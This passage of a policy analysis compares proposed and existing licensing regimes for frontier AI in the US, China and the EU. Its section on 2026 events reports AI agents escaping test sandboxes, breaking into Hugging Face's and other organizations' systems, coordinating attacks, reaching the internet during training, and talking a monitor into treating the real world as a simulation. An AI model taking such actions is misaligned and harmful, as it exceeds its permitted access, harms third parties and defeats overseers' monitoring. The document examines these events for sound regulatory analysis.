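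Anthropic faced a license requirement in June. For 18 days, it could not lawfully serve a foreign user without the department's permission. The administration argues that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that companies make the decisions. That fairly describes the framework's legal form, and it may describe how the framework works for a developer that nobody in government is worried about, but it does not describe what happened to Anthropic.

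The GPT-5.6 preview came from a request backed by a credible threat, which is weaker than a license but can have the same effect. As far as the public knows, the August framework invites developers to submit models for review. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the stronger claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The two June cases support the claim that the criteria are unspecified, but they are weak evidence that this happens regularly.

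A request can also leave a company worse off than a refused license would. Refusal is a decision, with a date and an author, that the applicant can challenge. OpenAI received nothing of the kind. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use this freedom to favor a friendly company, or to give one political party a new model before an election. It presents these as possibilities and not as things that have happened, and it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by a court. A draft bill from Anthropic would go further and leave suspension to a federal judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

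### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot open to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system.

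The company first tests its own service. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and access to the model. Officials test the model with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. Approved services appear on a public list. A company that builds an app on a listed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

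A technical document from February 2024 set out what companies should test. It listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The main requirements had pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
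| Training data, read by staff | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions in the bank | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions in the bank | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test is a sensible addition, because a chatbot that refused every question would do very well on the previous test. A national standard with much the same approach replaced the document in November 2025.

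These tests mainly cover what a chatbot says. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or biased, but not if they are working instructions to break into a power station. A model that is very good at hacking might pass easily if its developer had trained it to be careful about politics.

The rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but the security assessment has no published deadline, and companies often describe waiting several months. One developer told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were never clear, so it asked other companies what to change. Foreign politics may also affect approval. Apple and Alibaba reportedly submitted AI features for Chinese iPhones in February 2025, and Apple still had not launched them there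 at the end of the year.

The regulator had nevertheless approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and roughly 750 by the end of 2025, an average of between eight and nine new ones a week that year. Many are specialized services for a single industry. The regulator doesn't publish its refusals, so outsiders can't calculate how often it rejects applicants.

The Measures exempt research, development and use that do not involve a service to the public in mainland China. A company therefore does not need to file to train a model of any size, use it internally indefinitely, or sell it only to foreigners. The training data is examined after training, when the company applies to open the service.

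In practice this filing requirement is a deployment license, because a public service must wait for approval that officials can refuse. Chinese law, however, treats a "filing" as different from a license. The Administrative Licensing Law gives officials 20 working days to decide on a license, with a possible extension of ten, and requires them to give reasons for a refusal. It also prevents a ministry from creating a new license through its own rules, such as the Measures. Calling the requirement a "filing" leaves a chatbot company without those protections, much as the word "voluntary" does for an American developer.

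### Notification in the European Union

The developer in the running example plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission. Because the developer knows this from the outset, its two-week deadline for giving notice may pass before the 29-day run ends.

The developer can argue in the notice that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model in any of these cases, so notification is a form of registration as the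 term has been used here.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a risk. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce it, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

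At the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how readily it will use them. Fines also take time, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

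The European Commission's power to withdraw a model resembles the power to revoke a license, but the provider doesn't need approval before release. The provider can keep earning money from the model while the Commission gathers evidence. Under a licensing system, it would lose revenue while it waited for approval. The European system works tolerably for models on the developer's own servers, but badly for models with open weights.

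### Deadlines, appeals and reach

| | Consent before release | Published criteria | Deadline for officials | Challenge by the company | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, June 2026 | Yes, for foreign users | Legal grounds, but no technical test | None for lifting the controls | Lawsuit, on narrow grounds | After release |
| US voluntary framework | Officially no | Classified threshold; unpublished procedure | Up to 30 days' early access | No rights under the order | Before release |
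| China | Yes, in practice | Risk categories and pass marks | None for the security assessment | General administrative law | Before public release |
| European Union | No | Compute threshold and duties in the Act | Not applicable to release | EU courts | Notice during training or later; enforcement after release |

The right to challenge the American export controls in court is limited. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, which leaves mainly claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. According to Mayer Brown, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June, claiming that the department had exceeded its powers. A short ban can also escape review. The department withdrew the controls before the end of the month, so a court may decide that the customer's case is moot.

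The American cases suggest that reviews can be quick. OpenAI's model went from preview to general release in 13 days, far less than the months that Chinese applicants describe. But CAISI could consult the company's experts and had only one or two models to consider. The 30-day period in the June order would also be too long for the developer in the running example, which updates its model every three weeks. If each update went through the full period, the next would be ready before officials had finished. Section 3 of the order does not mention updates.

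It is much harder to tell whether any of these reviews made people safer. CAISI's results for GPT-5.6 are not public, and nobody has shown what changed in Fable between June 12 and July 1 to make it safe enough for everyone. If no serious attack followed, that could mean Anthropic's new commitments worked, or that the flaw was as minor as the company claimed. China's experience doesn't help answer this, because its officials are testing for different harms. It does show that a regulator can publish pass marks without publishing its own test questions, which the United States has not tried.

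The three governments also differ in whom their decisions affect. The EU can remove a model only from its own market, and China's filing rules protect only the public in mainland China. The American letter was aimed at foreigners everywhere, but Anthropic could not separate them from its American users, so it cut off both. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and, according to Sobhan, saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A deployment license in a developer's home country determines what its customers abroad can use, and they have no vote there and usually no way to appeal.

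## Comparing what each license catches and what it costs to run

Government controls so far mostly concern a model's public release, but in 2026 some of the worst reported failures happened inside companies, during training or testing. These failures allow a rough test of the four licenses. Officials' workload also matters, because a license that covers every danger on paper achieves little if they have no time to read the applications.

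### Five events of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research and not intended for release.

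Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during similar tests, the earliest in April. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environment, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that neither company knew the environment was connected to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

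On September 20, an OpenAI agent that should have had no live internet access during a training run sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused all training, and all other work involving tools, for its most capable models.

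Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes goals for security and other safety work in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

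The table assumes that all four licenses existed at the time. Its last two columns are judgments, and no outside investigation has tested them.

| Event | License that fits the moment | Judgment: a condition that might have prevented it | Judgment: could a regulator have known enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Developer and site; training license in May and June | Monitor every internal test, and stop a run if its agents reach the internet | Yes, by asking which tests had no monitoring |
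| Anthropic's models break into other organizations | Developer | Check that a contractor's test machines are offline before each test | Yes for the check; no for how the models would behave |
| OpenAI's training run of September 20 | Training | Prove in a drill that an alert stops the run | Yes for the drill; probably no for the gap in the controls |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deployment | None needed, since OpenAI held the model back | Yes, if it saw the internal tests |
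| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Developer | Get consent before weakening a safety policy | Yes, because the policy was public |

### Failures before release

A license for public release would not have covered the break-ins or the September training run. Extending it to real work inside the company, as suggested earlier, would not have helped much, because that scheme requires only notice of closed tests. The break-ins are a good reason to require more than notice for tests that involve hacking.

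A deployment license could make such accidents more common, because it would require more tests with the safeguards off. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for that kind of test. Government testers can have similar accidents. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A regulator that requires hacking tests should therefore have to meet the containment rules it sets for everyone else.

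A training license might have given the earliest warning of the Hugging Face break-in. During training in May, agents were already leaving messages for one another, and on May 26 one of them reached the internet without permission. If OpenAI had been required to report this, officials could have heard about it about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that isn't enough to tell whether its training would have crossed a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

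But a company can report only what its staff recognize as important. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how far it went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A developer license could name the person who must hear about such an alert and require a pause until she has decided what to do.

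OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its models in many large training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. An examiner could have found this gap in an afternoon by asking for a list of unmonitored activities, without having to predict how the agents would escape. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was judging its own monitoring in hindsight, so the estimate may be generous, but even a few hours' warning would have been useful.

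A site inspection would have been less reliable. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time, so an inspector might well have passed it. In Anthropic's case, an inspector could have found the problem just by trying the internet connection. But a site license based on computing power would probably not have covered Irregular's test environment, because the model can run on the developer's servers while the contractor supplies a few ordinary machines for it to attack. The duty to check therefore belongs in the developer license, and should apply wherever the developer lets someone use an unreleased model.

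The September incident is more awkward for supporters of licensing, because OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its controls. It had restarted a large training run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements, much as a license holder might after satisfying a regulator. It had also told staff who received the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear whether the September alert was one of these, but the confusion over whether to stop the run suggests the written rule was not enough.

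OpenAI's safety case, the argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. A regulator might well have accepted this. Officials could have added a drill in which OpenAI triggered a false alarm and showed that the run stopped.

A license would probably have led to the same decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also have put the reasons on record and prevented OpenAI from reversing the decision on its own if a rival released something similar. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite this case, since OpenAI gave up a planned product without any law requiring it to.

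Anthropic's February decision to drop its pledge supports the opposite conclusion. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. If Anthropic's pledge had been a license condition, the company would have needed the regulator's agreement to drop it. Officials might have agreed, particularly if they shared the company's worry about competitors. But if the condition had bound every American developer, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop it.

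The developer license does well in this comparison partly because of the events chosen. None of the five involves customers misusing a released model, which a deployment license is best placed to prevent. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. A fair comparison would include all 44 incidents and cases of customer misuse.

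### Counting the decisions

Suppose there are eight frontier developers, and each has four sites, starts six large training runs a year, and makes twenty releases or updates a year. These numbers and the amounts of work in the table are only illustrative. The last column assumes that each official works 44 weeks a year.

| License | Decisions in the first year | Assumed work per decision | Officials needed |
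|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 8 | 100 person-weeks | 18 |
| Site | 32 | 50 person-weeks | 36 |
| Training | 48 | 20 person-weeks | 22 |
| Deployment | 160 | 20 person-weeks | 73 |

A government that required all four licenses would make 248 decisions and need about 149 officials, not counting staff for inspections, appeals or investigations. Deployment licenses would require 73 of those officials, nearly half. If officials spent only ten person-weeks on each release, 36 would be enough, so the staffing estimate depends heavily on how thorough the review is.

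The design of the licenses matters at least as much. If developer and site licenses lasted three years, the regulator would renew about three companies and eleven sites in an average year. Licensing two-year training programs would replace 48 decisions a year with about four. If a change plan approved in advance covered 18 of each developer's 20 updates, 16 releases a year would need a full review. The total would fall below 40 decisions a year, though someone would still have to read the training-run notices and check that the other 144 updates were minor. If checking each minor update took one person-week, the deployment staff would drop from 73 to about 11.

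Published counts of large models give some idea of whether 48 runs a year is realistic. In mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that the total would reach 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP. These counts are cumulative, and a developer may do several runs to produce one model, so they don't convert directly into license applications. Still, 48 runs a year looks high for the next year or two if the threshold is 10^26.

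Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under it, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff might prefer this threshold, although it would no longer cover dangerous models once they were not close to the frontier. Both forecasts count models but not the updates that follow, so they are of little use for estimating the work of licensing deployments.

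### Finding the staff

An agency of 149 people is small for a safety regulator. Britain's nuclear regulator has about 700 staff for roughly 35 licensed sites, about as many as in the illustration, though it also has other duties, such as regulating nuclear transport. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on things other than frontier models.

The companies can put far more people on a problem than a regulator can. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as many people as the imaginary regulator would have for eight companies. Regulators also compete with developers for staff. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's frontier AI law, now works for the state's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined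 OpenAI. The report warns that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

Governments could build expertise by starting with registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, how they trained and tested it, and what they know about its dangers, but they would not have to pass any test. The registry's staff would learn how the technology was changing, and could later form the core of a regulator if the evidence showed one was needed.

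Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that an applicant may legally work. This would spare the government much of the policing. Officials could suspend a registration to halt a dangerous model's use, so the scheme would have some of the force of a license without requiring them to make 160 advance decisions a year. It would have done nothing to stop the break-ins of 2026, because it covers only models that developers seek to deploy, and officials would therefore have had no reason to hear of OpenAI's research model.

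### Evidence and delay

More staff would not solve the problem of evidence. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review those. Officials who spent one minute on each flagged record would need about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for 90 people.

A regulator would therefore have to use AI, perhaps even the developer's own model, to read the evidence, and AI makes mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

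Officials who acted quickly might also have imposed the wrong condition. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a more thorough assessment, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and dismissed evidence that their targets were real, and it admitted that it should not have been so confident about what the models believed. A regulator relying on the July report would have ordered a better-sealed test environment, which would have been worthwhile but would have left the models just as reckless. Anthropic's pre-release test results would not have helped either, because they gave no warning of misbehavior this serious.

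Training evidence is no easier to review. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty in some way, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Officials outside the company could hardly do better, so a training license should probably require developers to have a sound process for checking tasks and let officials sample the results.

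A license could at least improve access to the evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They learned a lot, including that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI had decided which week of activity they would examine, as Greenblatt (2026) notes. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks for its own case, with an option to extend. A regulator with inspection powers could choose the period itself and look for incidents that the company had not found. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents.

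Delay is the easiest cost to calculate. If each of the 48 training runs were delayed ten days while 100,000 rented chips sat idle, at the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier, developers would lose about $2.3 billion a year. The true cost would be lower because developers would use most of the chips for other work.

Even a fast regulator would be too slow to intervene in an incident. OpenAI's agents shared their first Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and by July 12 they had extensive control over several of its computing clusters. A useful license condition has to be in force before an incident starts and work without anyone contacting the regulator.

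### Private evaluators

If the government can't hire enough experts, it could authorize private organizations to do the testing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which the government would approve several private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

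Private bodies could probably pay more than a government agency and adapt their methods more quickly to new models. Ball also wants the bodies to compete, so that better or cheaper ways of checking developers can spread. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball would guard against this by having the government oversee the certifiers, but doing that well takes some of the same expertise that the government lacked in the first place.

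Aircraft certification shows how delegating checks to the regulated company can go wrong. The FAA would need a far larger staff without the manufacturers' employees who do much of its checking. When it certified the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated program, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA also delegated to Boeing the review of the flight control program that later contributed to both 737 MAX crashes.

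In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when that program activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that those employees had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

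Those employees depended on Boeing for their salaries, so an independent evaluator should be in a better position. But it may still depend on the developer for most of its income, and with only eight possible customers, losing one would hurt its business. Independence doesn't guarantee competence either. The test environment with the open internet connection belonged to Irregular, an independent partner. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to follow a set of security practices, but a regulator should set those rules rather than the company being examined.

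Three state measures divide the work differently. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, closely resembled Ball's plan. The attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, the organization behind the bill, was one of Ball's employers when he wrote his paper. The legal protection gives developers a reason to seek certification, but a carelessly issued certificate could leave a victim with nobody to sue.

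The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before auditing AI systems, and the agency would take reports of misconduct. The bill would also bar auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. Enrollment is a form of registration and involves no test of skill, so the bill would make bad auditors easier to trace but would not keep them out.

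Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own rules and whether staff knew who could stop a test. Sampling records would be less effective. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six involved break-ins, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have worked much better.

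ARI objects that no private market can yet provide this kind of assurance. It wants the government to do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if good private evaluators emerge, while keeping the final say. That would avoid relying on untried firms, but it requires the government to hire experts when they are hardest to find.

A reasonable division would let private evaluators run the tests while officials decide on new companies, unusually capable models and anything that weakens a safeguard. The United States made a similar correction after the 737 MAX crashes. A law of December 2020 restricted what the FAA could delegate on critical new features and gave the agency a say over which company employees could act on its behalf. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final certificates for some individual aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks,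 which lets officials see whether Boeing misses problems that they would catch.

An AI regulator could repeat some of the evaluators' work for the same reason, but it would have to repeat a lot of it. Suppose an evaluator reviews 40 of a year's 160 releases and wrongly approves four. If officials recheck four of the 40 at random and make no mistakes, they have a 36% chance of finding at least one of the bad approvals. Rechecking ten would raise the chance to 70%. If officials rechecked ten for each of the four evaluators, they would repeat 40 reviews a year, a quarter of the work they had hoped to delegate.

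## Proposals that combine licenses, and rival bills without them

Most proposals to license frontier AI would control more than one stage of a model's life. Their drafters have to decide how one permission affects another, because a developer may pass one test and fail the next. Several rival bills in Congress avoid this problem by requiring no permission. They would make developers disclose, test or wait, and some would let an official or a judge stop a dangerous model.

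### One license or a chain of them

The simplest arrangement is a single license that covers a project from the first day of training until the developer withdraws the model, with conditions for each stage. Smith allowed for this in his scheme, and the hold points in British nuclear licenses work similarly. The developer in the running example would apply once, naming the rented site and the 10^26 FLOP run. The license would let training begin, but officials would have to see the first test results before staff could use the finished model, and the rest before customers could.

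Under a single license, the same officials read a developer's forecasts and see the results, so they learn how much to trust its next forecast. They can also make bargains that span stages, such as asking for less testing before release if the developer promises at the outset never to publish the weights.

The drawback is that officials have to write the conditions for release before anyone knows what the model can do. A vague condition such as "release only if safe" postpones the decision, and a precise one may address the wrong danger. A single license must also have a single holder, but the developer in the example does not control its landlord's building.

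The alternative is a chain of separate licenses, each required for the next. Before a developer could apply to train a model, it would need a developer license, and the site's owner would need a site license. The developer would then have to cite its training license when it applied to release the model. Even a company that could hide a training run would have a reason to apply, since it could never lawfully sell a model trained without a license. Officials would also make each decision when the evidence for it exists, and they could refuse a release without revoking the earlier licenses.

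A chain of licenses takes longer to obtain, however. If officials made the four decisions one after another and each took 30 days, the developer would wait 120 days for a training run that lasts 29 days. Reviewing the company and the site at the same time would cut the wait to 90 days. The developer's next model would need only a training license and a deployment license, which would take 60 days.

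When a project needs several licenses in sequence, the applicant may have spent most of the money before the last decision. American utilities once needed a construction permit to build a nuclear reactor and then an operating license to run it. The Long Island Lighting Company began building the Shoreham plant in 1973 and had nearly finished when, in 1983, the county government concluded that it could not evacuate the area safely after an accident. In 1989 the company agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and had never supplied power commercially.

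That same year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced the combined license, which settles most questions about the site and the design before construction starts. An AI regulator could do the same for the company and the building, and agree not to reopen those questions without new evidence. It could not safely agree to this for the model, because the most important evidence appears only during and after training.

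### Two designs from 2024

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), which would sort AI systems by how much concern they raised. Developers would need permits both to train and to deploy high-concern systems, while makers of narrow tools such as fraud detectors could use a quick exemption form. The bill would also register hardware by having companies report when they bought, sold or rented large numbers of advanced chips. It included emergency powers to stop a dangerous system quickly.

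The bill was domestic, and a reader's comment on *RTFB on the new proposed CAIP AI bill* objected that it contained no plan for diplomacy and no role for the State Department. The reader argued that if superintelligence might cause human extinction, the United States would need to coordinate with other countries, and that otherwise the new agency was probably unnecessary. The second claim goes too far, because an agency could be useful against harms well short of extinction, such as theft or cyberattacks. But an American permit would indeed do nothing about a model trained elsewhere.

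No member of Congress introduced the model bill. The Center for AI Policy ran short of money and closed in 2025.

In October 2024, ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, published a more ambitious plan, *A Narrow Path*, which called for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would issue three licenses: one for operators of large data centers, one for developers to train a model above a computing threshold, and one for developers to make major improvements to a licensed model for a new application. The third license addresses the problem of updates because it applies to changes in a model's abilities rather than to its first release.

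*A Narrow Path* also proposed banning particular abilities, such as breaking out of a controlled environment, and no license could override these bans. No government has adopted the plan. ControlAI has since focused on persuading legislators, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

### The permits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

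Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Like *A Narrow Path*, the bill combines a ban with a permit system, and most of the publicity has been about the ban.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill begins with a pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, lasting until a federal review process is working. The 29-day training run in the running example would cross that threshold on its third day. A new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, would write the safety rules with advice from a board of scientists. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the government could set up the department and hire experts, which gives opponents of AI a reason to hope for delay.

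Once the rules exist, companies would need the government's authorization to develop or distribute an advanced model, and the model itself would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies would also have to submit plans to the department before development starts, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The final approval is a deployment license. The earlier requirements are partly a developer license, because a company can lose its authorization to operate, and partly a training license, because it has to describe its plans in advance.

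The distinction would greatly affect the number of licensing decisions. In the earlier illustration, licensing companies required eight decisions and licensing runs required 48 a year. The bill's lower threshold would raise the second number further, because many models trained with more than 10^25 operations use fewer than 10^26.

Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. This is a power to inspect rather than a site license, because the data center itself would not need permission. It would help officials find unmonitored tests of the kind that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But a developer that rents its infrastructure can give access only to the parts it controls,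 so the duty would also have to apply to the company it rents from.

The secretary could decide what counts as "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as the technology changes. This makes sense because better training methods would soon make a fixed threshold outdated, and Congress rarely amends a technical law as often as every two years.

The same power could let a secretary bring in hundreds of small developers or exclude a favored company. It also fits poorly with the clear standards that American courts expect when a license affects speech. Congress could reduce the danger by listing the factors the secretary must consider, requiring public comment on each change, and giving developers several months' notice so that a company doesn't learn partway through a training run that it now needs a permit.

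The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Certain company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Other people could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. The company could forfeit assets and intellectual property connected to the violation, and the sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty". In their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

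Forfeiture could be more useful than the prison terms because it could settle who takes custody of the weights when a developer loses its authorization. If the weights count as intellectual property connected with the violation, the government could seize them, though it would need a secure place to store them.

### The ban, and the models just below it

The ban on superintelligence allows no exceptions by application, whereas the permit system is based on the assumption that many advanced models will receive permits. Congress could enact either part without the other, and separate votes would make the bill's merits easier to judge.

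Sanders and Casar changed the definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* during September. An early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This might have outlawed models on sale at the time, since many products already match people at a broad range of tasks. Their later announcement covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

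The later wording is narrower but still hard to apply. A prosecutor would have to say which domains count, which humans to compare the model with, and whether a model that beats most doctors but not the best ones "exceeds" them. A developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, so it could build an illegal system without intending to. Because the prison terms require recklessness, a developer that stopped as soon as its tests showed the problem would have a good defense against them.

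The bill also prohibits a third category of systems, those with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Among these, Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. In the sponsors' announcement, Casar adds the capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

Some of these characteristics would work well as tests for a permit. Officials could ask whether a model gives meaningful help to people planning a biological weapon, and a developer could try to remove that ability. Deception is a much worse criterion. Any chatbot that can play a character or write a convincing advertisement has some capacity to deceive, and a bank may want one that can imitate a fraudster to train its staff. Unless the department set a threshold for each characteristic, the prohibition could cover nearly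 every model that needed a permit.

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. This suggests the sponsors expect some developers to find a precursor, fix it and continue. A license condition could do the same with less uncertainty, because developers would know before training which results would require them to stop.

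A few employees of leading laboratories support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

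The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' worries, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, a provision that the reader found missing from the 2024 model bill. But the domestic pause would start first, so American developers would stop while foreign ones continued, and the sponsors would depend on export controls and diplomacy to slow the foreign developers in time.

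That objection is weaker against the permit system alone. A developer that gets a permit in 30 days loses 30 days to its foreign competitors, while an open-ended pause could delay it by a year or more.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill without a license is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. That draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The 149 officials in the earlier illustration, at an assumed $300,000 each, would cost less than half of that annual amount, so a budget of this size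 could support a licensing agency.

The FRONTIER Act lets a frontier developer or a member of the public report an incident to the government confidentially. None of these duties requires a company to wait for the government's consent. An incident report may lead a developer to stop or bring another agency into the case, but it comes after something has gone wrong. Even if officials had received an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, they would have needed another law to order OpenAI to change its tests.

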